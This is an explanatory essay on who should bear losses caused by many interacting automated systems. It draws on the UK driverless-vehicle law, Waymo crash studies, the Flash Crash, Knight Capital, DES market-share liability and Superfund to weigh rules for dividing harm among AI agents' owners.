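The scheme does little to solve the incentive problem that Shavell identified. The insurers and manufacturers settle by dividing a single loss among themselves, so each still gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Some claims may be too small to justify the cost of an investigation. The insurer then absorbs the loss, and the manufacturer is affected only if higher premiums put buyers off.

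Most of the wider system is not yet in operation. Parliament passed a second law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, to govern which cars may drive themselves and who answers for them. The full framework, including companies' duties to share data with insurers, should take effect sometime in 2027, according to HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026). The 2018 rules on who pays will stay. One part of the 2024 act came into force on May 15, 2026, together with a permit scheme that allows passenger trials without a driver. By September 4, no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026).

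Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3 under ordinary private hire licenses. A licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat and remains legally responsible for the car throughout the journey. A crash in one of these cars would presumably raise the usual questions about the driver, so the service does not test the insurer-pays-first rule. HCR Law warns that insurers have no specific guidance on claims from trials. Britain is not relying on liability alone, since officials will decide which cars may run before any insurer has to pay for a crash.

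### What the driverless fleets' records show

There is much more evidence from the United States, where Waymo has offered rides without a driver since 2020. Waymo (2024) compared its liability claims with those of human drivers, based on a study with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving the newest cars. Liability claims are a useful measure because people make them only when they hold Waymo responsible, but the company had an obvious interest in the result.

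More independent evidence supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The study covers less than a fifth of the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026.

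In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records, which described 977 separate incidents. Removing those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736. Based on the descriptions, the researchers judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% of these to the police. They concluded that this method cannot keep up as fleets grow. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies publish little or nothing about the miles they drive, and no national rule requires them to.

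*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an association of American insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently from human ones. Insurers can predict accidents better than a regulator only if someone collects such data. Regulators' orders, not the prospect of paying damages, produced the crash reports that researchers now use. California began requiring them in 2014, and the federal road safety agency followed in 2021.

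The figures also don't prove that liability made Waymo careful. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that damaged public confidence enough to shut down rival programs. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A company that could lose its business after one crash has reasons to be careful well beyond the damages it would owe.

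The records also contain little about collisions between two automated systems. In the areas and years that IIHS studied, people drove about 222 billion miles, roughly 4,400 for every driverless Waymo mile. Most of the cars a Waymo met therefore had human drivers, and many of the automated ones were other Waymos running the same software. The study offers some support for Shavell's view that both cars influence a collision. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, which suggests that the way a car moves affects how often others hit it.

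### What insurers of software agents would lack

An insurer can price coverage for a robotaxi because it can count miles and crashes and compare them with long records of human driving. Software agents have no comparable unit. An insurer could count transactions or hours of operation, but buying from a familiar supplier carries a very different risk from negotiating with an unknown company's agent. There is also no long claims history for the human staff whom agents replace, so insurers lack the baseline that police crash records provide for cars.

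A crash is also obvious right away. Someone has a dented door or a broken arm, and the other car is a few feet away. When several firms' agents interact badly, the loss may first appear weeks later as an odd price or a corrupted database, and each firm holds its own logs. The insurer-pays-first rule would be hard to copy because the victim has to know which insurer to call. Nobody keeps a common record on the open internet, but if the agents met in a single marketplace, its operator could keep one, and both the British rule and Shavell's would become more practical.

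Road accidents seldom spread. A collision in Phoenix does not cause another in Los Angeles, and the damage from any one crash is limited, so an insurer with many policies can average out its losses. Self-driving cars weaken this advantage somewhat, since one faulty update could affect a whole fleet at once, and AI agents weaken it much more. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect agents to run on a few general models from a few developers, so one model's failure could hit many businesses together. Insurers cannot average out these correlated losses. The report also distinguishes failures of ability, the most likely cause of harm from self-driving cars, from failures in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. Failures of ability should become rarer as the technology improves, while failures over goals may do more harm as systems become more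 capable. An insurer that set its prices from past claims would then tend to charge too much for cars and too little for agents.

The two-party calculation changes with the number of parties. If ten firms' agents together caused a loss, Shavell's principle would require each firm to bear all of it, for a total of ten times the harm.

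## The 2010 Flash Crash: a loss with many contributors and no clear cause

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Trading programs with many different owners produced the crash together, and none of the owners intended it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) spent nearly five months reconstructing the crash from trading records, but people still disagree about who caused it.

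### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous that day, and buyers were growing scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Reporters identified the seller as Kansas-based Waddell & Reed, according to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

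The company handed the job to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. The program ignored price and time, according to the regulators' joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If volume then doubled, its selling target would double too, even if the increase came only from other programs passing the same contracts back and forth.

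High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold little, were among the first buyers of the E-mini contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets, also bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon resold what they had bought, often to one another. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

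By 2:45:28, the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' standing orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb, but many individual shares were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

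The program that supposedly started the crash kept selling after the pause, until about 2:51, and sold more than half of its 75,000 contracts while the price was recovering.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators began their account with the large sell order but did not put all the blame on it. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". The exchange defended the seller, pointing out that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and calling the way the company had placed it consistent with market practice.

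Kirilenko and colleagues, several of whom had worked at the CFTC, examined trades from more than 15,000 accounts over four days. They classed the 16 most active intermediary accounts as high-frequency traders and found that they traded during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. In an early slide presentation of *The Flash Crash*, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash".

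Traders can behave as usual and still contribute to a loss. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell significantly further as they sold. The published study draws no conclusion about causes from its statistics, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other. It is also not an independent check on the official account, because the regulators had relied partly on an early version of it.

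In 2015, American prosecutors named a new suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home near London's Heathrow airport. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he admitted one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He agreed to give up $12.9 million in gains, according to Markets Media's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing*. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors had praised his help in catching other cheats. His trades "may have contributed" to a $1 trillion sell-off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

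The evidence supports little more than the claim that Sarao may have contributed to the crash. The government's theory was that his fake sell orders had made the market look weak for hours. But he had switched off his main spoofing program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later re-examined the trading data and concluded that market conditions and the fund company's order were enough to set off the crash, and that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused it. Because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested the government's theory.

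### Whom to charge, and for how much

Under a strict liability law, a court would not have had to ask whether the fund company's program was careless, but it would still have had to decide who caused the harm. The fund company is the obvious defendant, and Sarao is another. About 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, but many of them were buying, which slowed the fall, and the high-frequency traders were buying and selling within the same few seconds. A court might also have considered the exchange, which set the market's rules and decided when its safeguard would act.

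The size of the bill is just as uncertain. Dividing $1 trillion among 250 firms comes to $4 billion each. Yet nearly all that value came back within half an hour, and an investor who ignored the market that afternoon lost nothing. The people who lost were mostly those who sold at the bottom. Take someone who owned 100 shares worth $50 each and had a standing instruction to sell if the price fell too far. If the shares sold at $25, that investor lost $2,500, and whoever bought them gained $2,500. (The exchanges canceled trades at prices 60% or more away from the earlier ones, so they would have reversed a sale at $15, but a sale at $25 stood.)

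A court compensating investors would award this investor $2,500. An economist adding up the harm to society would count the sale as a transfer and look for other costs, such as lasting damage to confidence in the market, which are very hard to price. Even under strict liability, a court could not have identified the cause or measured the harm with any confidence.

The fund company also had its own reason to sell carefully, since getting 1% less for the whole order would have cost it, or its investors, $41 million. Within the previous year, it had taken more than five hours to sell an order of the same size, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. On May 6 it finished in about 20 minutes. This comparison would have been the best evidence in a negligence claim, though the company could have cited the exchange's view that the company had followed normal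 practice.

### When "but for" gives no answer

Courts usually decide whether a defendant caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Without OpenAI's agents, nobody would have broken into Hugging Face in that way, so the test works there, but it can fail when many parties contribute to a harm.

Suppose ten factories each tip one barrel of a chemical into a river. One barrel is harmless, but five are enough to kill the fish. If any one factory had held back, the other nine barrels would still have killed them. Each factory can therefore prove that the fish would have died even without its barrel, so under the but-for test no factory caused the deaths.

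The same thing happens when either of two causes would have been enough alone. In 1920, the Minnesota Supreme Court heard a case in which a fire from a railway engine had merged with other fires and burned a property owner's land. The railway could argue that the other fires would have burned the land anyway, but the court held that it was liable if its fire had been a substantial factor in the damage. American courts have generally refused to excuse defendants in such cases.

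A harm that arises only from a combination of actions raises a different problem. Suppose one shop's pricing agent always sets its price just above a rival's, while the rival's agent always matches the highest price it finds. Either rule is harmless on its own, but together they push the price up without limit, and customers overpay. The loop would not have formed if either shop had used a different rule, so under the test each shop caused the entire loss. The test gives no way to divide the loss between them.

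Legal scholars have proposed a broader test, which asks whether the defendant's conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Any factory's barrel together with four others makes a fatal set of five, so all ten factories caused the fish to die. A court can reach this sensible answer only because it knows that five barrels are fatal. Nobody knows which combinations of conditions would have produced the Flash Crash. To determine whether the fund company's order would have caused a crash on a calmer day, or whether a slower program would have been safe, a court would need a model of how thousands of traders would have reacted to events that never happened. That is very close to the prediction that liability was supposed to make unnecessary. The broader test would also count almost everyone who sold that afternoon as a cause of the crash. Courts may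 excuse trivial contributions, but then a large loss made up of trivial contributions goes uncompensated.

### Agents that are individually harmless

Researchers who design tools for investigating AI agents have met the same difficulty. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing systems of several agents, works through an incident in which two agents make proposals and a third issues the harmful command. If an investigator replays the incident and changes the behavior of only one proposing agent, the harm still happens, because the other's proposal is enough to cause it. The harm disappears only when the investigator changes both, so scoring agents one at a time assigns no responsibility to either. *AUDITA* assigns each of the two proposing agents half the responsibility.

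Even that division depends on which proposals the third agent relied on. If it relied on only one, the agent that made the other was an unused backup and bears no responsibility. According to *AUDITA*, a system can settle the question by recording at the time which proposals the command cited, and nobody could recover that information later from a transcript.

*HANSARD* (2026), another design for investigating agents, measures how far a harm belongs to the group. It compares how much removing all the agents would reduce the chance of harm with how much removing each one separately would. A score near 1 means that no single agent was decisive. A score of zero or less means that individual agents were decisive, as in a chain where any one of them could have prevented the harm. A dishonest operator could spread a harmful act across redundant agents so that no single one appears to matter, but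 doing so raises the score. The score does not show how to divide the blame, and *HANSARD* warns against reading the remainder as individuals' shares.

Better records would solve only some of these problems. Reid and colleagues distinguish what they call diffuse causation from cases in which investigators lack a full record, or have one but struggle to find the decisive step. In diffuse causation, many individually reasonable actions combine to cause a harm. No decisive step exists, and investigators can attribute the harm only to all the participating agents as a group.

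Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, put the but-for test in terms of probability. A party's causal contribution is the chance of the harm given what happened, minus the chance if the party's decisions are taken out and the rest stays the same:

*contribution* = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | what happened, without the party).

They would divide responsibility in proportion to this number, counting only harms the party could reasonably have foreseen, and assign the rest to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation. The formula gives zero for both of *AUDITA*'s agents, so all responsibility passes to the institutions. A victim might still receive compensation, but neither agent's owner would have a reason to be more careful.

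All these methods need evidence, and when the agents belong to different companies, no one company holds all of it. Srinivasan (2026), a law student at Berkeley, describes an agent built by one company that hands a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third's. No one chose that combination, and a deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim could see what the intruders did, but OpenAI held the logs that identified them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats this split in evidence as a general problem and proposes a way for victims to have a model's vendor trace an agent's actions to the account that ran it.

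Srinivasan would require a log entry every time one agent hands work to another, a verifiable identity for every agent, and an explicit rule for allocating liability. One option is to presume that the company whose agent coordinated the others is mainly responsible. This would let a victim sue without reconstructing the whole chain of handoffs. The rule suits a system in which one agent directs the others, but the E-mini market had no coordinator, and neither would a marketplace in which agents only trade.

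A court could also avoid the causal question by holding liable whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, set out this argument for making the providers of AI agents liable, since users often cannot detect or fix a defect, though they add that providers may resist because they cannot foresee how customers will use their agents. In the Flash Crash, the cheapest precaution may have been the exchange's five-second pause, which did not require knowing why prices were falling. Within weeks, the SEC approved pauses for individual shares, a form of ex ante regulation that limits a loss whatever its cause.

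### Fifty firms and one loss

Even if investigators could establish what caused a loss and agreed that fifty firms had contributed equally, the firms might still have too little reason to be careful. Suppose the firms' agents trade in the same marketplace and their combined behavior causes an expected loss to outsiders of $30 million a year. Each firm can spend $30,000 on a precaution that cuts the expected loss by $500,000, whatever the others do. If all fifty take the precaution, they spend $1.5 million and reduce the expected loss by $25 million, to $5 million.

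Each firm can spend $30,000 on a precaution that reduces the total loss by $500,000. If the law splits the loss equally among fifty firms, a firm that takes the precaution lowers its own bill by only $10,000. No firm does so, although each precaution is worth nearly seventeen times its cost. Equal shares would still work with up to sixteen firms, because each would save at least $31,250. With seventeen, each would save only about $29,400, so none would take the precaution.

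If the firms agreed to act together, each would spend $30,000 and cut its expected share of the loss from $600,000 to $100,000. A marketplace could write the precaution into its terms of entry, but any firm that secretly skipped it would be $20,000 better off, so someone has to check. Where nobody runs the marketplace, there may be no one to make the agreement or enforce it. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about testing agents in combination. Each company pays for its own tests while everyone shares the benefit, so a company acting in its own interest spends nothing on them unless regulators require it.

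Shavell's rule for colliding cars would charge each firm the full loss. A firm would then save $500,000 by spending $30,000, so all fifty would spend it. But together the fifty firms would expect to pay $250 million a year for an expected loss of $5 million. Each would expect to pay $5 million, so a firm whose agents earn less than that would leave the market, even if its presence adds little risk.

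The calculation also assumes that each firm's precaution works regardless of what the others do. In some systems, one careless firm is enough to cause the whole loss. A firm that expects even one of the other forty-nine to be careless will then see no benefit in its own precaution and won't buy it, even if it must pay for the full loss. Charging every firm for the full loss can therefore lead all of them to take care, but doesn't guarantee it.

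### What Holmström and Segerson require someone to know

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows that the problem with dividing liability into shares is general. The paper models a team whose members produce something together, where an outsider can observe the total output but not each person's effort. The same argument applies to losses. A firm takes the right amount of care only if its own bill rises by a dollar whenever the joint loss rises by a dollar. If the fifty firms' bills must add up to exactly the loss, each bill rises by an average of only two cents. No way of dividing the loss avoids this, so the total that the firms pay must be allowed to differ from the harm.

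Holmström proposed bringing in an outsider who sets a target for the group. If the members reach it, they keep everything they produced, and if they miss it, each one pays a penalty. For the fifty firms, a regulator could set a target loss of $5 million and fine every firm more than $30,000 if the loss was higher. If losses were perfectly predictable, every firm would take the precaution as long as it expected the others to, and nobody would pay a fine. The outsider has to know how small the loss would be if all the firms took proper care, but does not have to watch any of them. Real losses also depend on luck, so careful firms would sometimes be fined. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal also objected in 1984 that an outsider who collects the penalties gains when the team fails, and could profit by secretly paying one member to slack off.

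Kathleen Segerson's *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988) deals with pollution from many sources, such as fertilizer washing off farms into a lake. An inspector can measure the pollution in the lake but cannot tell how much came from each farm. Under Segerson's scheme, every farm pays when the total is above a target and receives money when it is below. If the rate equals the full harm from each extra unit of pollution, every farm has the right incentive to limit its runoff, as if it were the only farm on the lake. Applied to the fifty firms, the scheme would charge each firm the full amount by which the joint loss exceeds $5 million, and pay each firm the difference when the loss is smaller.

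| Rule | Each firm's saving from the $30,000 precaution | Firms that act | Expected loss to outsiders | Expected total that firms pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the loss | $10,000 | None | $30 million | $30 million |
| Full loss charged to every firm | $500,000 | All 50 | $5 million | $250 million |
| Every firm charged for the loss above $5 million and paid for any shortfall | $500,000 | All 50 | $5 million | $0 |

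The last rule gets the incentive right without collecting fifty times the harm. It doesn't compensate victims for the remaining harm, so they need another source of payment. The regulator has to measure the total harm and estimate what it would be if everyone took care. A mistake in that estimate doesn't weaken the incentive, but it is expensive. If the regulator estimates $5 million and the true figure is $6 million, the firms together overpay by $50 million a year. Segerson also allowed for a fixed penalty when pollution exceeds the target. To set it correctly, the regulator must know what precautions cost the polluters and how well they work. In either version, each polluter has to know how its own conduct affects the total.

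This scheme works better for lake pollution than for crashes, because inspectors can measure pollution every month. Suppose the fifty firms' remaining $5 million of expected loss comes from a 5% chance each year of a $100 million crash. In a typical year there is no crash, so the state pays each firm $5 million, or $250 million in all. In a crash year, each firm owes $95 million, and the group owes $4.75 billion. The payments average out to zero, but few governments would pay firms $250 million in a year without a crash, and many firms could not pay $95 million after one.

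### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

All these schemes aim to make each firm bear the full cost of its actions. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, already bore the full cost of its own trading. On the morning of August 1, 2012, a faulty program lost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a trading function Knight no longer used, and the eighth server still had that function. When the market opened, that server began sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. While trying to process 212 customer orders, it sent millions of its own, and Knight bought and sold more than 397 million shares in 154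 companies. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse because the old function began running there too.

Knight's mistake moved the prices of many shares, which harmed some outsiders, but the firm and its shareholders bore the trading loss. Within days, Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors, and it merged with a rival the next year. No court had to identify the cause or divide the harm. Knight did not foresee the loss, even though it had always known that it would have to pay for its own bad trades.

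Knight's loss shows that a firm can have every reason to prevent a loss and still not know how it will arise. One disaster cannot show that incentives are useless, because nobody hears about the mistakes that careful firms avoid. Knight could easily have found the fault. It had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and before the market opened its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Nobody acted on them because the company did not treat such messages as alarms. Knight's engineers could also inspect every line of the code involved. A company whose agents deal with forty-nine other firms' agents cannot do that, so even if it has to pay for the full loss, it may not know which precaution to take.

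A limit on the total position Knight could build up would have reduced the damage even if no one had foreseen the fault. In 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct market access to have controls on their financial risk. It found Knight's controls inadequate and fined the company $12 million, much less than Knight had already lost.

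## DES and toxic waste sites: how law has divided harm among many defendants

Long before AI agents existed, courts had to divide harm among companies whose contributions no one could separate. In March 1980, the California Supreme Court let a woman injured by the drug DES claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their sales. In December, Congress passed the Superfund law, which can make one company pay to clean up a waste site that hundreds of others also used.

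### Two hundred makers of one pill

DES (diethylstilbestrol) is a synthetic estrogen. American doctors prescribed it to prevent miscarriages until 1971, when studies linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California put the number of manufacturers at about 200. All used the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. The cancer took at least 10 or 12 years to appear, and by then many records were gone. In *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1990), decided by the Supreme Court of Illinois, the claimant knew the color, size and dosage of her mother's tablets, but the clinic had dispensed them only as "Tab 98". The doctor and the person who bought the clinic's drugs had died, and 81 companies had sold tablets of that strength.

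Judith Sindell, who said DES had given her a malignant tumor, sued 11 drug companies. In the closest precedent, a 1948 case, two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third man, and one had hit him in the eye. The court made each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his. That seemed fair because one of the two must have hit the man. But only five DES makers remained in Sindell's appeal, and quite possibly none of them had made her mother's pills. Sindell also argued that the companies had acted together, but the court in her case rejected this because manufacturers in every industry rely on one another's tests.

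The court created a new rule instead. A claimant must sue companies that together made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then pays a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

Suppose a claimant has lost $1 million and sues three companies with 50%, 30% and 10% of the market. Under the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), they owe her $500,000, $300,000 and $100,000. The remaining $100,000 is the share of companies that have closed or that she could not sue, and she bears that loss herself. The court reasoned that if any one company had to pay everything, its liability would depend on its wealth rather than on the likelihood that it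 had caused the injury.

In any single case, a company that sold 30% of the DES pills probably did not make the ones that caused the injury. Over 1,000 cases, however, its pills caused about 300 of the injuries. Under market-share liability, it pays about 30% of the total damages, which matches the harm it did. Under the ordinary rule, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so this company would never pay anything. It would then have no incentive to be careful, as *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997) explains.

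Market shares give a weaker incentive than this suggests. Suppose the 1,000 injuries cost $1 billion and the company finds a way to make its own pills harmless, so the total harm falls to $700 million. If it still sells 30% of the pills, it pays 30% of the damages, and its bill falls from $300 million to $210 million. It has prevented $300 million of harm but saved only $90 million, while its competitors save the rest. Ben-Shahar traces this objection to a 1991 paper by Marino. If the company had stopped selling DES, and its customers had not switched to another brand, it would have saved the whole $300 million. The rule therefore gives a company a much stronger incentive to sell less than to make its product safer.

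### Why other states refused

By 1990, four states had adopted some form of market-share liability, each with different rules. Washington let a claimant sue a single company and presumed that all defendants had equal shares until they proved otherwise. Wisconsin told juries to also weigh each company's conduct, including whether it had tested the drug or warned of its dangers. New York used national sales figures and made companies pay even if they proved they had not made the pills the claimant's mother had taken.

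Illinois refused to adopt market-share liability, mainly because nobody had the data it required. After more than four weeks of evidence about the DES market, a Los Angeles trial judge had concluded that the necessary sales figures did not exist. In the Illinois case, 63 of the 81 possible makers never came before the court. The Supreme Court of Illinois added that a claimant who cannot name the maker may do better than one who can, since a known maker may be bankrupt, and this gives claimants a reason not to search hard for the maker.

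Iowa's highest court compared market-share liability to an insurance plan invented by judges, and thought the legislature should decide whether to have one. Missouri's highest court argued that it would do little for safety, because companies would face liability whatever precautions they took. In *Sutowski v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1998), the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled it out for all product liability cases.

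Courts have been even more reluctant to extend the rule beyond DES, because few products are as alike across manufacturers as DES was. Some asbestos products are much more dangerous than others, for example, so a company's sales are a poor measure of the harm it did. Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, a law firm's survey openly hostile to the rule, lists recent refusals in cases about robocalls and, in June 2026, ultra-processed food. A Georgia statute bans market-share claims against manufacturers. Wisconsin now allows them only for physically identical products, and only if the claimant sues companies that together hold at least 80% of the market.

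The survey's one recent exception is a 2015 ruling in New Hampshire about MTBE, a gasoline additive that had polluted the state's groundwater. Different companies' gasoline mixes in pipelines and storage tanks, so the state could not identify whose had leaked. A jury put the damage at about $816 million and Exxon Mobil's share of the gasoline market at 28.94%, so the company owed about $236 million. Dividing damages by market share works when the products are interchangeable and sales data exist.

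### Superfund and the company that pays first

Chemicals from many companies can leak into the same ground and create a single cleanup bill. Under the 1980 Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a site and recover the cost from its current owner, from whoever owned or ran it when the dumping took place, from companies that arranged to have waste taken there, and from haulers who chose the site. Liability is strict, so a company that followed every rule of its day must still pay. It is also retroactive, so it covers waste that companies dumped decades before the law passed.

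Courts usually make this liability joint and several as well, so the EPA may collect the whole cost from any one responsible party. A company that has paid more than its part can then sue the others for contribution, meaning their shares of the bill. Judges may divide the cost using any factors they consider fair, such as how much waste each company sent, how toxic it was and how careful the company was.

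Suppose a cleanup costs $10 million. Company A sent 40% of the waste, company B sent 20%, and company C, now bankrupt, sent the other 40%. The EPA collects everything from A, and A sues B for contribution. If the judge goes by volume and divides the bankrupt company's part in the same ratio, A ends up paying twice as much as B:

| Rule | A pays | B pays | The public pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million |
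| Joint and several, before contribution | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Joint and several, after contribution | $6.67 million | $3.33 million | $0 |

A defendant can avoid joint liability by showing a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted a very rough basis. A chemical distributor in Arvin, California, had spilled pesticides for 29 years, partly on land it rented from two railroads, and had then gone out of business. To find the railroads' share of the harm, the trial judge multiplied their share of the site's area (19%), the fraction of the period for which the distributor had rented their land (45%), and the fraction of the contamination caused by the chemicals that mattered there (two-thirds). This gave about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for errors. The Supreme Court upheld that figure by eight votes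 to one and cleared Shell, which had supplied some of the pesticides. The government had to bear most of the cost.

This kind of arithmetic works only if the harm grows roughly in proportion to the amount of waste. In 2012, a federal appeals court refused, at an early stage of a case, to divide the cost of removing toxic chemicals called PCBs from a Wisconsin river. The company NCR argued that it was responsible for only a small part of the PCBs, but that part alone would have required much the same cleanup.

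### What the lawyers cost

Superfund became notorious for its legal bills. The EPA negotiated with companies or sued them, the companies sued one another and their insurers, and the insurers had disputes with their own insurers. *Fixing Superfund*, by RAND, a research institute that studied the program for years, estimated that transaction costs, such as legal fees, made up 32% of what responsible parties had spent on the country's priority sites through 1991. The Congressional Budget Office estimated 27% for federal and private spending together.

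RAND's figure works out at 47 cents for every dollar spent on everything else. That is high, but lower than in ordinary accident lawsuits, which Shavell estimates cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. The figure also covers the program's early years, and companies spend on lawyers before they spend on cleanup.

*Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992) found that transaction costs' share of spending varied considerably between sites and between payers. It was about 21% for very large industrial firms but 88% for insurers, who spent much of their money disputing whether old policies covered pollution. Any plan to insure AI agents faces the same risk if the policies are vague about which harms they cover.

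Contribution also drew in many small businesses. RAND's *Releasing Small Firms from Superfund Liability* found that, at sites where the liable parties had sent or hauled the waste, between 44% and 63% of the firms had annual revenue of $3 million or less. At one Pennsylvania landfill, the companies the EPA sued brought in other parties, which brought in still more, including a Gettysburg restaurant that had thrown out food scraps. In 2002, Congress exempted many of those who had sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid waste.

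Superfund also shows that retroactive liability can do little to prevent harm. CBO estimated that 70% of all Superfund liability could come from activities before 1981, and billing a company in 1985 could not change how carefully it had run a factory in 1970. Liability for those earlier activities could raise money, but the law could only affect how companies handled waste after they knew the rule.

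### What is an agent's share?

A court would have to decide what to count before it could divide a loss among AI agents by market share. Suppose three firms' agents together cause a $10 million loss in an online marketplace. The first agent constantly checks prices but can't buy anything, the second negotiates at length and places a few orders, and the third does most of the buying.

| What the court counts | Price checker | Negotiator | Buyer | Buyer's bill |
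|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls (requests sent to other systems) | 80% | 5% | 15% | $1.5 million |
| Tokens (units of text that the models process) | 30% | 50% | 20% | $2 million |
| Value of transactions | 0% | 40% | 60% | $6 million |
| Authority granted (spending limits) | 0% | 10% | 90% | $9 million |

The buyer's bill varies sixfold depending on the measure, and nothing about the loss shows which measure is right. If firms pay by the call, they will bundle several requests into one, and if they pay by the token, their agents will send shorter messages, but neither change makes the marketplace safer. If firms pay according to the authority they grant, they have a reason to lower their agents' spending limits, which reduces the damage from a runaway loop even if nobody foresaw it. This is the most promising measure, but it works only for harm that agents do by spending, and an agent that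 feeds false prices to the others may have no spending authority.

All four measures share the weakness of the DES rule. If a firm makes its agent safer but leaves its calls and limits unchanged, it still bears the same share of a smaller total loss, so most of the benefit goes to the other firms. Courts would also object that agents are not interchangeable. The exception would be firms that use the same model for the same task, when the victim can't tell whose agent did the damage. But that victim would know who developed the model and could try suing the developer.

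Another approach divides responsibility according to control. *AI Agents, Liability and Lessons from the Automated Vehicles Act* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Responsibility stays largely with the user at the lowest levels and shifts toward the developer as the user loses control. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility between an agent's user and its developer, but it provides no rule for dividing a loss between the owners of two agents.

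The deeper difficulty is that a loss from interaction may have no natural shares. Ben-Shahar gives the example of two fires that meet and destroy a field. The first fire alone had a 10% chance of destroying it and the second a 20% chance, but together they had a 50% chance. There are at least three plausible ways to split the bill:

| Method | First fire | Second fire |
|---|---|---|
| By the risk of each fire alone (10 and 20 points) | 33% | 67% |
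| By the risk alone plus half the extra risk from combining (20 and 30 points) | 40% | 60% |
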